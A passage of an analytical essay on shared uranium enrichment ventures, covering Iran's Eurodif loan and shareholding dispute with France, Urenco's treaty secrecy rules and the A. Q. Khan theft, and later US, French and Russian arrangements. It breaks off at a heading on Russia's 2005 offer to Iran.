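The partners' safeguards duties began when uranium reached them. Iran accepted IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material in May 1974, according to the IAEA's *Annual Report 2004* (2005), so any fuel from Tricastin would have come under inspection in Iran. Belgium and Italy came under the IAEA's 1973 agreement with Euratom in February 1977, and Spain joined it in April 1989, ten years after the plant opened. The IAEA could therefore follow the enriched uranium into most of the partner countries even if it never inspected the plant that made it.

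It is unclear whether IAEA inspectors ever visited the Eurodif plant. The 1978 agreement does not name any plant, and according to Hiroshima for Global Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to NWS and Non-Parties to the NPT*, the agency does not publish how many inspections it makes in nuclear-weapon states. The same page reproduces the IAEA's 2019 list of French facilities under safeguards, which includes one enrichment plant. Eurodif's plant closed in 2012, so the entry most likely refers to the centrifuge plant that replaced it. The lists for 1981 to 2012 might show whether the IAEA selected the older plant, but an entry would not prove that inspectors went there, because the lists also cover facilities that merely contain safeguarded material.

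### Iran's billion dollars

Under an agreement made in December 1974, when the French prime minister, Jacques Chirac, visited Tehran, the Shah of Iran's government lent $1 billion to the French Atomic Energy Commission, the state body behind the French enrichment programme, to help build the Eurodif plant. In return, Iran could buy 10% of the output, which at full capacity was about 1.08 million SWU a year, enough for some ten large reactors. In 1977 Iran paid another $180 million, which Arms Control Today describes as an advance for enrichment services and another source counts as part of the loan. The difference matters because a borrower has to repay a loan, while a seller can try to keep an advance if the buyer cancels.

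After the revolution of 1979, the year the plant opened, Iran's new government cancelled the agreement and stopped paying. Ayatollah Khomeini was not interested in nuclear power at first. Iran then asked for its billion dollars back with interest. The French companies replied that Iran owed them damages for the enrichment services it had ordered and the French reactors it had agreed to buy.

Each side now had a claim on the other. The French companies asked French courts to freeze the loan repayments that the Atomic Energy Commission owed to Iran. This kind of order, called a conservatory attachment, freezes a debtor's assets until a court or tribunal has decided the main claim. If granted, it would give the French state a legal reason not to pay Iran and give the companies security for their damages.

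Iran's defence was state immunity, the rule that protects a foreign state's property from seizure. Courts make an exception for property that a state uses in trade, but money waiting for repayment is not obviously in use for anything. In *Republic of Iran and Others v. Sociétés Eurodif and Sofidif* (1984), a French ruling of 21 April 1982, the court had to consider whether the funds belonged to a specific commercial activity, and whether enriching uranium was commerce or an act of government. The companies also had an argument from Iran's contracts, which provided for arbitration under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce, a business body in Paris. If Iran had given up its immunity by accepting those rules, the nature of the funds would not matter.

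France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, ruled in the same litigation on 14 March 1984 that a foreign state's property is immune in principle, but that a creditor can seize it if the state had assigned it to the private-law commercial activity that gave rise to the claim. The rule became a standard reference in French law on immunity. Whether the repaid money met this test remained a question of fact, because the contracts did not say expressly what the money was for.

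The parties were still arguing about that five years later. *Islamic Republic of Iran and Others v. Société Eurodif and Others* (1992), a ruling of 20 March 1989, addressed whether a judge could use any kind of evidence to find out what the funds were for, and whether a court could freeze them while arbitrators were hearing the main dispute. Iran treated the freeze as interference with the arbitration. To the companies, an award would be worth little if the money had already left France.

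The governments were negotiating at the same time. On 17 May 1987 Iran's parliament ratified an agreement to send the loan dispute to international arbitration, according to *Majlis Approves Arbitration for Eurodif Dispute* (1987) in MEES, a Middle Eastern energy newsletter. Under the agreement, France would repay $330 million, a third of the loan. MEES's *Franco-Iranian Loan Negotiations Pick Up* reported hints of flexibility on both sides, but the two governments did not settle until the end of 1991.

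Under the settlement, the French firms received compensation for their losses, partly through an export insurance company, and Iran received $1.6 billion, which covered its $1 billion loan and $600 million in interest over seventeen years. If Iran had received everything at the end, it would have earned about 2.8% a year. The earlier part-payment raises that rate only somewhat. American consumer prices rose more than two and a half times over the same period, so Iran got back considerably less purchasing power than it had lent.

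Owning part of Eurodif did little for Iran in this dispute. Iran had no vote that could hold up the plant or stop sales to other customers while France kept its money, and French courts decided whether its assets were immune from seizure. France was in a difficult position too, because it owed a large debt to a hostile government from which French companies were demanding damages. The French government also accused Tehran of being behind attacks in France and on French interests abroad, which it saw as pressure over Eurodif.

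### Why Iran kept its shares but got no fuel

Iran's shares in Eurodif and its right to the uranium were separate. Iran kept its shares, which it held through Sofidif, when it cancelled its uranium purchases in 1979. Eurodif never delivered any fuel to Iran. By the time of the settlement, Iran had changed its mind about nuclear power and wanted the uranium under the old contract. France refused, saying the contract had expired in 1990. Western countries had already imposed sanctions on Iran by then.

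The sources disagree on the basis for Iran's right to a tenth of the output. Arms Control Today ties it to Iran's loan, which would mean that the right could lapse once France had repaid it. Wikipedia ties it to Iran's shareholding, which would have made it harder for France to justify refusing to supply the uranium while Iran still owned the shares. The original agreement would settle this.

On the French account, the question no longer mattered legally after 1991. In a statement reprinted by الطيارة, the Foreign Ministry said that under that year's accords Iran has no access to the technology and no right to take enriched uranium. Iran kept only a financial holding. According to an annual report the ministry quoted from Areva, the state-owned company that then ran Eurodif, Sofidif sat on Eurodif's supervisory board, received its share of the dividends and passed them on to its own shareholders.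 Many terms of the 1991 accords are still secret, so it is hard to know why Iran accepted this. It may have cared more about the money, and for France, leaving the shares where they were was cheaper than buying Iran out.

According to the Sunday Herald's *Iran has shares in French nuclear facility*, Sofidif earned £12 million in Eurodif dividends in 2005. That was about €17.5 million at the time, close to the "17 to 18 million euros" that a journalist at the ministry's briefing thought Iran had received. The journalist probably mistook Sofidif's whole dividend for Iran's share. If Sofidif passed all of it on to its shareholders, Iran's 40% would have been about €7 million.

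Iran also stopped receiving its dividend, the last benefit it had from the shares. In December 2006 the UN Security Council's resolution 1737 froze the assets of Iran's Atomic Energy Organisation, which held the Sofidif shares. A French decree of February 2007 then required the economy minister's approval for payments to anyone on the UN list, and the ministry said that France was not granting it for the dividend. Iran still owned its tenth of Eurodif, but it could not receive the dividend without French approval.

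The Sunday Herald wrote that Iran had been learning about enrichment technology through its shareholding, and quoted a consultant, Mycle Schneider, who called Iran's involvement an illustration of hypocrisy. The evidence was that Iran appointed members of Sofidif's board and that the company's stated purpose included taking part in the study and operation of diffusion plants. But a stated purpose does not show that anyone handed over designs, and the French ministry denied that Iran had any access. Diffusion know-how would also have been of little use for the centrifuges Iran was building at home.

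Iran concluded from France's refusal that foreign supply is unreliable, so a country that wants nuclear power should make its own fuel. It has used the episode to justify its national enrichment programme and to question later offers of a share in plants abroad. France maintains that Iran broke the contract and owed money for it, that the contract then ran out, and that the agreement Iran signed in 1991 left it no claim to the uranium.

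The French account of who broke the deal is stronger, since Iran had cancelled the uranium that Eurodif did not deliver. Iran has a better case about the refusal after 1990, when it wanted to buy again and still owned part of the plant, but its ownership made no difference. Urenco's partners are better protected, because the company must try to fill their orders and they can use their vetoes to retaliate. A veto would not have forced France to ship fuel to Iran, but France would have had more to lose by refusing.

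### Closure, and what remains of Sofidif

In 1988 the plant was renamed after Georges Besse, Eurodif's first chairman, whom a far-left group had murdered two years earlier. World Nuclear News' *French enrichment plant to close in 2012* reported that two French companies, Areva and the national power company Électricité de France, had agreed to reduce production to the technical minimum and run the plant until the end of 2012 while a centrifuge plant took over. Électricité de France supplied the plant's power and would be able to sell its own customers the electricity the plant no longer used. According to الطيارة, the plant shut on 7 June 2012.

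The closure ended Eurodif's income from enrichment and left the cost of cleaning up a very large contaminated site. الطيارة, writing during the nuclear talks with Iran, repeated an estimate that France might owe Iran tens of billions for Iran's stake in the company. That looks far too high, since dividends of €7 million a year for 2006 to 2012 would total about €50 million. The same article suggests that the clean-up could cost several times what the consortium had earned, which would leave little for shareholders to divide.

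Eurodif Production, the subsidiary that operated the plant, ceased to exist on 31 December 2019, according to INSEE's *Situation au répertoire SIRENE* (2026), an extract from the French business register. Orano's *Annual Activity Report 2025* still lists Sofidif at 31 December 2025, under its full Franco-Iranian name, with a capital of about €21 million. Orano, Areva's successor in the nuclear fuel business, owns 60% of Sofidif through a subsidiary. The report does not name the owner of the other 40%, which belonged to Iran's Atomic Energy Organisation in 2007, or state whether Sofidif still has any shares in Eurodif.

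## Protecting centrifuge designs: the A. Q. Khan theft and the plants in the United States and France

France kept Eurodif's diffusion process to itself, but Urenco's three founding governments pooled their centrifuge work. German drawings went to Dutch engineers, and each government depended on the other two to protect its secrets. The three agreed rules for doing so in 1970. By 1976 A. Q. Khan, who had worked for a Dutch contractor, was building a centrifuge programme in Pakistan.

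### Common rules that each partner applied at home

Article V of the Treaty of Almelo, in the text the UK government published, makes the secrecy rules in Annex II part of the treaty. The partners signed an interim secrecy agreement on the same day as the treaty, apparently so they could exchange documents during the sixteen months that ratification took.

Annex II protects classified information, documents and equipment that the partners exchange, as well as anything the joint work produces that they classify under a common policy. Its main rules are:

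- Each government applies its own national security measures, which may not fall below minimum standards that the three have agreed.
- Each government names an agency to enforce the rules on its territory.
- A government that receives a secret document marks it with its own equivalent grade and may not lower the grade without the sender's consent.
- Documents cross borders by diplomatic bag or another secure channel that the agencies accept.
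- Visitors to restricted areas need a clearance from their own state, whose agency must vouch for them in writing beforehand.

The Joint Committee settles questions about secrecy and may ask any national agency for a report, though that agency's government could probably veto the request. Annex II gives no partner the right to inspect another partner's firms, and it does not mention contractors, although they did much of the centrifuge work.

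If secrets go missing, or if there is "reasonable suspicion" that someone has disclosed them, the government holding them must tell the state they came from without delay, or the Joint Committee if the secrets arose from the joint work. The state where the loss happened has sole charge of the investigation and any prosecution. The others may give evidence to its authorities, who must later tell them the outcome. The partners therefore shared a standard, but each decided alone whom to clear, how closely to watch its firms and when a suspicion had become reasonable.

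### How Khan got in

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist with a doctorate from Leuven in Belgium, joined FDO in May 1972. FDO was an Amsterdam engineering laboratory that worked for Ultra-Centrifuge Nederland, the Dutch shareholder in Urenco. Khan was not a Urenco employee or a citizen of a partner state. The Dutch domestic security service checked him, and the authorities let him work with material that had a low security classification. He had lived in Europe for about ten years, and the clearance application reportedly described his wife as Dutch, although she held a British passport.

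FDO soon ignored the limits of this clearance. Within days of starting, Khan visited the plant at Almelo, which his clearance did not cover, and he later went back. In the autumn of 1974 he spent sixteen days there helping to translate German documents about a newer centrifuge. India had tested a nuclear device that May, and Khan had since written to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his help.

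Frits Veerman, a photographer at FDO who worked closely with Khan, saw centrifuge drawings at Khan's home and warned his superiors, who did not act. FDO later dismissed Veerman. By October 1975 Dutch officials were worried enough to have Khan moved away from centrifuge work, but they did not arrest him. Ruud Lubbers, the minister of economic affairs at the time, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch to leave Khan alone so that it could watch him. His account needs corroboration, because he was recalling events from thirty years earlier and it takes some of the blame off his own ministry.

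In December 1975 Khan left for Pakistan, supposedly on holiday, and resigned from there. He wrote to former colleagues asking for more information, and in 1976 he took charge of Pakistan's centrifuge project. The Dutch public learned of the affair mainly through a German television programme in March 1979. The government then asked officials from several ministries to investigate, and they reported to parliament in 1980. They found that Khan had seen secret material beyond his clearance, and that FDO, Ultra-Centrifuge Nederland and the ministries had not supervised him properly. They thought Pakistan had probably obtained important centrifuge knowledge through him, though they could not prove exactly what he had taken.

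Under Annex II, only the Netherlands could prosecute Khan. In 1983 an Amsterdam court convicted him in his absence of trying to obtain secret information, based on his letters, and sentenced him to four years in prison. An appeal court overturned the verdict in 1985 because the authorities had not properly served him with the summons. By then Pakistan was enriching uranium. Khan's suppliers and associates later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

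Germany lost the most from the translation work, since the documents were German and access to them depended on a Dutch clearance. The rule on visitors did not help either, because it assumes that visitors come from a partner state whose agency can vouch for them, and Khan was a Pakistani citizen who entered Almelo as a contractor's employee. The minimum standards that the three governments agreed on may have covered such people, but the treaty itself does not.

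The later Treaty of Cardiff, signed by the three Almelo governments and France and reproduced in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology* (2007), allows only people who need classified information for their work to see it. It also bars anyone who is not a national of one of the four states from material graded confidential or higher unless a committee of the four governments agrees. Under that rule, Dutch officials could not have let Khan see such documents on their own authority. The agency concerned must also report any loss to all the other agencies and tell them what it has done to prevent another.

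### What uranium accounts cannot show

Euratom's inspectors were responsible for Almelo while Khan was visiting the plant. Even if they had weighed every cylinder and accounted for all the uranium, they would have had no sign of the theft, because Khan took no uranium and copying a drawing leaves nothing missing.

The harm from stolen designs also appears at another site, which inspectors may not know about. The IAEA can look for signs of such a site in, for example, trade records and environmental samples, but it has no routine duty to check how well a plant's contractors guard their drawings. The partners relied on inspectors from outside the host state's government to protect the uranium, but on the host state's own police and security service to protect the designs.

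### Do national programmes leak less?

Many secrets have leaked from national programmes too. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, gave the Soviet Union details of the wartime bomb project without any help from a foreign partner. The Soviet Union in turn lost the modern centrifuge design through Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer whom it had captured at the end of the war and put to work on enrichment. After his release in 1956, he rebuilt much of the work from memory at the University of Virginia and then helped the West Germans. The European designs that Khan studied owed much to his work.

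If the Dutch had developed centrifuges alone, they would probably still have hired FDO, and FDO might still have hired Khan. Joint ownership therefore did not cause the contractor's carelessness, but it did put German documents within Khan's reach. In a purely Dutch programme, he could have stolen only Dutch ones.

A simple calculation separates these effects. Suppose three countries each use ten contractors, and each contractor has a 2% chance of a serious leak in a given period. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one leak among n contractors is

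1 − (1 − 0.02)^n

The chance that at least one contractor leaks is about 18% for one country's ten contractors and about 45% for all thirty, whether or not the countries pool their work. A country that works alone exposes its designs only to the 18% risk from its own firms. If all thirty firms can see everything, each country's best design faces the 45% risk, and one leak can expose all three designs.

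Real firms do not see everything, and a joint programme may need fewer of them because it does the work once instead of three times. Common minimum standards may also make each firm more careful. Still, the calculation fits what happened to the German documents, where one careless contractor was enough to expose a shared secret.

Others exploited this after Khan. In the late 1980s, former employees of MAN Technologie, a German company that had worked on centrifuges for Urenco's programme, sold centrifuge information to Iraq. A Munich court convicted one of them, Karl-Heinz Schaab, in 1999. Schaab was a German citizen, so a nationality rule would not have stopped him. Sharing fewer designs with fewer people protects against leaks by citizens and foreigners alike, and the later treaties moved some way towards this.

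### Washington: Urenco's plant in New Mexico

The first of these treaties concerned the United States, which already had nuclear weapons and centrifuge research of its own. Urenco wanted to enrich uranium there with American partners, but it could not apply for a licence without showing secret information to American regulators. An agreement (FCDO, 1990) let Urenco transfer as much classified and commercial information as the licences required.

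The full agreement followed on 24 July 1992. Bundesgesetzblatt, the German law gazette, published the text in English, Dutch and German in *Gesetz zu der Vereinbarung vom 24. Juli 1992* (1994). The agreement entered into force on 1 February 1995, according to *establishment, construction and operation of a Uranium Enrichment installation* in the Verdragenbank, the Dutch treaty database. It covers a plant to be built "in the United States" without naming a site, which proved useful when Urenco and its partners gave up their first project, in Louisiana, and the plant eventually opened at Eunice, New Mexico. The American partners have since left, and Urenco owns the plant alone.

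In a black-box arrangement, the host uses centrifuges, but usually nobody on its side may see their design. The American government got somewhat more access. Under Article VIII, classified information goes first to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the American licensing body, which must protect it at least as well as the European governments did. The Commission may not lower the information's secrecy grade without the consent of the Tripartite Agency, a role that the three European secrecy agencies take in turn. Article XI forbids the American government to use the information for any other purpose, commercial or otherwise, unless the three governments agree in writing. The technology may go from the United States only to one of the other parties.

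The host can therefore look at what it must regulate, but it may not build on what it learns. These articles give the European governments no right to check that American officials comply, so they rely on the American government's promise and on the Commission's duty to report any loss. Both sides had reasons to accept this. The Americans already knew how to build centrifuges, so they had less to gain from copying than Pakistan did, and neither side wanted a leak that would put nuclear weapons within reach of other countries.

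The two agencies consult each other about secrecy, but the agreement sets up no committee for this work like the one under the Treaty of Almelo. On the European side, that Joint Committee must still approve transfers of centrifuge information and equipment outside the three countries. In an agreement with the United States, the UK Government (2018) affirmed that cooperation under the Washington agreement was continuing, so Britain's departure from Euratom did not interrupt it.

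### Cardiff: France buys the machines without the designs

By the early 2000s the French company Areva needed to replace Eurodif's ageing diffusion plant, and it wanted Urenco's centrifuges. The two companies agreed in November 2003 that Areva would buy into Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), the centrifuge maker that Urenco now shares equally with Orano. They kept competing to sell enriched uranium while both bought their centrifuges from ETC.

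In the 1970s the Urenco group both designed centrifuges and ran them. After the deal, ETC did the design work, and the enrichment companies became its customers. Under the Treaty of Cardiff, signed on 12 July 2005 and in force since 1 July 2006, ETC owns the rights in whatever it develops, and the governments must help it obtain any centrifuge knowledge that arises in a plant using its machines. Urenco has licensed its older technology to ETC.

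Areva's purchase of half of ETC did not give it access to the centrifuge designs. Article VII requires each government to ensure that shareholders do not get classified information "by reason of such shareholding". The nationality rule admits French citizens, so a cleared French engineer who works for ETC can see the information the job requires, but an Areva director cannot claim the same information on the basis of Areva's shareholding. The arrangement restricts the access of Areva, the plant's owner, more than that of the French state, whose agency helps to enforce the secrecy rules.

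Areva called its new plant at Tricastin Georges Besse II. Orano owns almost all of it, and foreign customers hold small stakes. The enrichment company bought and owns the centrifuges, but ETC, which assembled them on site, still provides technical support. The French operator runs the machines without access to their interior.

The four governments supervise ETC through a Quadripartite Committee, where each has one vote and decisions must be unanimous. The committee approves transfers of ETC's technology outside the four countries, the sites of ETC's factories and any change in who controls the company. Unlike Urenco's Joint Committee, it has no vote on exports of enriched uranium or on the site of an enrichment plant. The Dutch government could delay Urenco's sale to Brazil in the 1970s, but it has no vote on whether Orano sells Brazil uranium from Georges Besse II.

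France also obtained protection against being cut off from centrifuge supplies. Article II entitles Urenco and Areva to as many centrifuges as they certify they need, and the governments must ensure that ETC does not discriminate between customers or plants in the four countries. The treaty runs for thirty years, so no government can withdraw on its own before 2036. In return, the governments promise not to impede the Washington agreement. France therefore cannot use its vote on the Committee to block the supply of centrifuges to Urenco's plant in New Mexico, which competes with France's own.

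The rule against discrimination could matter if Dutch, German or French representatives at ETC tried to vote down a sale of centrifuges for Britain's submarine fuel. Britain could argue that a military plant at Capenhurst would be a customer in one of the four countries, and that the governments have promised equal treatment. The others could reply that the treaty concerns commercial enrichment, a reading that several of its articles support. Neither argument is conclusive, but a quiet vote inside the company to block the sale would be harder to defend than it first appears.

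The partners asked more of France than they had asked of Britain. A side letter, printed in the Dutch treaty series (Tractatenblad, *samenwerking op het gebied van ultracentrifugetechnologie*, 2005), limits any French plant with ETC machines to uranium enriched below 20%. France must also put such commercial plants on its list for IAEA safeguards and give up its usual freedom to remove them. The IAEA still chooses which listed plants to inspect, and the governments promised only their best endeavours to bring its checks up to the level at Urenco's plants. France also had to adopt Almelo's secrecy standards immediately and keep them until the Committee agreed new ones.

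### Paris: the Idaho plant and the American review of data

Areva also wanted to build a plant with ETC machines near Idaho Falls. The Washington agreement could not cover it, because it dealt only with Urenco's joint venture and France was not a party. Five governments signed a new treaty in Paris on 24 February 2011. The treaty, published in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Establishment, Construction and Operation of Uranium Enrichment Installations using Gas Centrifuge Technology* (2012), covers any American plant with ETC technology that Urenco or Areva owns, except Eunice, which stays under the Washington agreement. It does not mention Idaho.

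Areva suspended the Idaho project in December 2011 for lack of money, weeks before the treaty took effect on 31 January 2012, and never built the plant. In 2024 Orano chose a site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, for an enrichment plant, which the treaty could still cover if Orano counts as Areva's legal successor.

The Paris text is also the clearest account of a problem that any foreign-owned plant in the United States has to face. American law treats much information about enrichment as Restricted Data, whoever produces it. When a European centrifuge runs in America, its performance records can become American secrets, and the firm that owns the plant may lose the right to send them home. The Washington agreement has an annex for this purpose, and the Paris treaty sets out the procedure in detail:

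1. The European governments, through the companies, write a Technology Guide describing the secret data they expect the plant to generate, with the normal range of each measurement and the extremes seen elsewhere.
2. The American government reviews and accepts the guide.
3. An American citizen working for the plant compares its data with the guide before anyone sends them to European nationals.
4. Data that fall within the guide can go, because they tell the companies nothing new. Anything outside it goes to the American government.
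5. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission audits a random sample of what the plant has sent, usually once a year.

If a batch of machines failed in a way that no plant in Europe had experienced, the company would badly want the records of the failure, but the procedure would hold them back. The American government would then consult the Europeans without showing them the data, and the Europeans could try to prove that they already knew what the records contained. If they could not, the plant would keep the information until the governments found a way to release it, which might require a separate nuclear cooperation agreement.

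The review even restricts what ETC's own staff may receive. French nationals at ETC may not receive data that would be new to Areva, and British, Dutch and German nationals may not receive data that would be new to Urenco. The treaty calls a transfer of new data a "remote possibility", and the companies have decades of records from Europe to put in their guides. The burden is therefore probably modest in normal years and highest after an unusual accident.

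The duty to report losses is also lopsided. The Americans must tell the Europeans if European secrets are lost in the United States, but the Europeans need not tell the Americans about the loss of secrets that did not originate in the United States. If another contractor in the Netherlands lost ETC's designs, the United States would have no right under this treaty to be told, even though the same designs might be in use on its territory.

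The Nuclear Regulatory Commission deals with a Quadripartite Agency that represents the four European secrecy agencies. The governments consult each other when they disagree about the treaty, and no committee votes on these matters.

| | Eunice, New Mexico | Georges Besse II, France | Planned plant, Idaho |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Washington, 1992 | Cardiff, 2005 | Paris, 2011 |
| Owner of the plant | Urenco | Orano, with small foreign stakes | Areva |
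| Owner of the machines | Urenco's American company | the French operator | Areva's American company, had it been built |
| Design and technical support | ETC | ETC | ETC |
| What the host may see | what regulators need, for that use only | what cleared French nationals need for their work | what regulators need, for that use only |
| Who decides | the Joint Committee on transfers from Europe; no joint committee with the United States | the Quadripartite Committee, unanimously | no committee; five governments consult |

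### A promise that follows the uranium

The Washington agreement restricts the use of the plant's output as well as its designs. Under Article III, the technology, the plant, the uranium in it, the enriched uranium it produces, and any plutonium that forms when a reactor burns that uranium "shall only be used for peaceful, non-explosive purposes".

A ban on explosive use alone would still allow submarine fuel, and Britain can rely on that gap in the Treaty of Almelo. The Washington agreement also requires "peaceful" use, which rules out submarine fuel, at least on an ordinary reading, so the United States could hardly argue that the agreement lets it make that fuel at Eunice.

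The promise still applies after Urenco sells the uranium, including to buyers abroad. Before the United States exports uranium from Eunice, Article VI requires it to obtain at least equivalent assurances from the receiving government. If Eunice sold low enriched uranium to a British customer, for example, Britain would have to promise peaceful use and could not pass the uranium to a military plant for further enrichment.

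### Fuel for reactors that make tritium

Tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen, raises the yield of nuclear weapons. It decays by about 5.5% a year, so a country that uses it in weapons has to keep replacing it. Since 2003 the United States has made its supply in power reactors at Watts Bar, run by the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company. The Authority puts rods containing lithium among the fuel, and neutrons from the fuel turn some of the lithium into tritium while the reactors continue to generate electricity for ordinary customers.

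The case for using Urenco's American uranium there is that the agreement defines special nuclear material as plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium. This leaves out tritium, so Article III covers plutonium produced with the fuel but not tritium. The reactor is also civil, and its electricity is a peaceful product.

The case against starts with the uranium, which Article III certainly covers. Its neutrons make tritium for warheads, so it serves a military purpose even if most of its energy goes to the grid. Lithium rods absorb neutrons, and a core that makes a lot of tritium needs more fresh enriched uranium to run as long, so some of the enrichment serves only the weapons programme. The text allows the uranium to be used "only" for peaceful purposes, and a reactor that also makes tritium for weapons does not easily meet that condition. This seems the better reading, although a party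 that wanted the opposite result could defend the other one.

The American government has in practice followed the stricter reading. It fuels tritium production with what officials call unobligated uranium, which carries no peaceful-use promise to another country. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the State Department lead a review of which uranium could serve this purpose. The question had become more pressing because the last commercial-scale plant in the United States using American technology had closed in 2013. Urenco (2017) described its American plant as enriching uranium for civil power generation, in full compliance with the Treaty of Almelo, but the Washington agreement would decide the tritium question.

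The promise in Article III covers only uranium from the American plant. Whether a customer could use, at Watts Bar, fuel that Urenco had enriched at Gronau would depend on the Treaty of Almelo, other agreements with the United States and any condition the Joint Committee attached to the export. The treaty's promises would not clearly prevent this use, because the fuel is far below weapons grade and the United States already has nuclear weapons.

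Georges Besse II is under even fewer restrictions. The Treaty of Cardiff has no clause like Article III that restricts how the enriched uranium is used after it leaves the plant, and its side letter limits enrichment but does not rule out uses such as tritium production. In March 2024 the French government announced plans to make tritium for its weapons in the civil power reactors at Civaux. France could use uranium enriched in ETC machines on its territory for this without breaking the treaty, but uranium from similar machines in New Mexico probably could not be used for the same purpose at Watts Bar.

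The United States has so far avoided a formal test of the question. It has diluted highly enriched uranium from its military stock to fuel the tritium reactors, and it expects this supply to last until about the early 2040s. In 2025 the agency responsible for American warheads hired the American company BWXT to build a pilot plant with centrifuges of American design. If that technology works on a larger scale before the stock runs out, the United States will not need Urenco's uranium for tritium. If it does not, the United States will have to ask the three European governments how they read Article III, or act on its own.

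## Shared enrichment as a substitute for national plants: Angarsk and the proposals for Iran

The United States and France already knew how to enrich uranium when they let in European centrifuges. Some governments have wanted joint plants for a different purpose, to persuade a country not to enrich uranium itself. The country would own part of a plant, usually abroad, and could count on a share of the fuel. In return, it would give up its own enrichment or promise never to start.

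### The 2005 expert group

In June 2004 the IAEA's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, asked an international group of experts to study the idea. Their report, *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (INFCIRC/640, 2005), gives priority to two tests: whether a joint plant lowers the risk that nuclear weapons will spread, and whether it gives its members a reliable supply of fuel. The group warned that it is hard to meet either test fully and harder to meet both. One reason is that a supplier with the power to cut off fuel to a country it suspects of seeking a bomb could also use that power against a country it merely dislikes.

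The group compared the options on seven points:

- **Non-proliferation.** Could someone divert or steal uranium, spread the technology, build a secret plant behind the declared one, or take over the plant?
- **Supply.** How credible are the guarantees, and is the price competitive?
- **Site.** The plant could stand in a country that already has the technology, in one that does not, or in a special zone where the host's jurisdiction is limited.
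- **Access to technology.** Partners could have full access, learn only to assemble or operate the machines, or learn nothing.
- **Involvement.** Partners could simply buy fuel, or they could own, manage, operate or even help design the plant.
- **Special safeguards.** Inspections could cover vital components as well as uranium, and could continue if the host left the arrangement.
- **Other inducements.** Trade benefits or security guarantees might persuade a state that fuel alone would not.

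Some of these points conflict, because partners who work in the plant are more likely to notice missing uranium but also learn more about the technology. The group therefore thought the Urenco model suited partners that already had their own know-how, and the Eurodif model suited groups in which most partners had none. It rated Eurodif higher for non-proliferation but expected it to appeal only to states that wanted just the fuel.

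This praise for Eurodif needs two qualifications. The group listed France among the countries whose enrichment plants were not under IAEA safeguards, so the better model depended on a host that already had nuclear weapons and no reason to cheat. The group also attributes Iran's exit from Eurodif, like Italy's, to falling demand for fuel, and leaves out France's refusal to supply Iran after 1990. That refusal would be the most important fact about Eurodif for a government weighing such an offer.

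The group recommended that participation in joint plants be voluntary, and that a state give up enrichment for as long as its supply contract lasted. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets each party in good standing choose its own fuel cycle, and the group thought a ban on national plants would change the treaty's bargain. Non-nuclear-weapon states would probably accept a ban only if it applied to every state and the nuclear-weapon states took further steps to disarm.

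### Angarsk: a share without the technology

Russia was the first to build a joint centre on these lines. President Putin proposed international enrichment centres in January 2006, and *Russia, Kazakhstan set up JV to enrich uranium* (RIA Novosti, 2006) described them as a way to calm tensions over Iran's nuclear programme. Russia placed the first, the International Uranium Enrichment Centre, at an existing enrichment complex in Angarsk, Siberia. On 10 May 2007 Kazakhstan became the first country to join (Dalton, 2007, *Russia and Kazakhstan sign Siberia uranium centre agreement*). *International enrichment centre agreement signed* (World Nuclear News, 2007) reported that any other country could join by signing a similar agreement. Russia then sent the IAEA a description of the centre, which the agency circulated as *Communication received from the Resident Representative of the Russian Federation*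 (2007).

*The Angarsk IUEC Wants You!* (Loukianova 2008) describes the centre's membership terms. Membership is open on equal conditions to countries that meet non-proliferation requirements and do not plan to develop their own sensitive nuclear technology. The benefits of joining should outweigh the disadvantages of not having a national plant. Foreign members do not get access to Russian enrichment technology. Russia also promised to put the centre's enrichment capacity under IAEA safeguards and to involve the agency in its management.

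The centre is a joint-stock company that may own nuclear material. Kazakhstan's state uranium company, Kazatomprom, has 10% of it, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium and Nuclear Power in Kazakhstan*. Ukraine and Armenia later took 10% each, which left Russia with 70%. Each foreign member had the same percentage as Iran had in Eurodif, and about as little influence. Russian company law requires three quarters of the votes to change a company's charter, so the three foreign members could block a change together, but none could alone.

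Safeguards at Angarsk began more narrowly than Russia had promised. Like Britain and France, Russia accepts IAEA safeguards only voluntarily. In January 2008 it told the agency that it was adding the centre to its list of facilities offered for safeguards, but Loukianova noted that they would cover only the centre's nuclear material and that the two sides still had no official agreement that autumn. By the end of 2010 Russia had also stored 120 tonnes of low enriched uranium at Angarsk, under IAEA safeguards, for countries that lose their supply for political reasons. Members could therefore have some assurance that the stored fuel existed, but inspectors checking it would not learn how the Russian operator ran its centrifuges.

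The arrangement has attracted few members. Russia's nuclear agency also promoted it to Japan, South Korea, Bulgaria, Slovakia, Finland, Belgium, Uzbekistan and Mongolia, and none of them is known to have taken shares. Even Armenia, with a single nuclear power plant, received a package that included a joint venture to mine uranium, help with reactor safety and a Russian commitment to build a new plant. None of the three foreign members had an enrichment industry to close. Angarsk therefore shows that a state without centrifuges may promise not to acquire them if the terms are good, but it is little evidence of what a state with thousands would do.

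Kazakhstan's other enrichment venture with Russia also shrank. In 2006 the two countries set up an equally owned commercial company to provide enrichment services. It considered adding capacity at Angarsk in 2009, but put the plan on hold in 2010 and relied instead on Russia's large plant at Novouralsk. Kazatomprom bought a 25% share in that plant in 2013, according to the World Nuclear Association. By January 2020 Kazatomprom had sold all but one of its shares in the joint company to its Russian partner, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Kazakhstan (almost) pulls out of uranium enrichment join venture with Russia* (2020). Both countries were still active in the international centre at that point, so Kazakhstan, the world's largest uranium producer, had given up nearly all of its larger commercial stake but kept its smaller one in the centre, which came with a political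 promise.

Ukraine's membership worked out worse, because Russia, its main partner in the centre, invaded it in 2022 and Ukraine stopped buying Russian nuclear fuel. It is unclear whether Ukraine still has its shares, but they could hardly secure its supply now. Ukraine could turn to Western fuel makers because a competitive market existed. The 2005 group thought this market already met most countries' need for assured supply.

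### Russia's offer of 2005 and Iran's counter-offers

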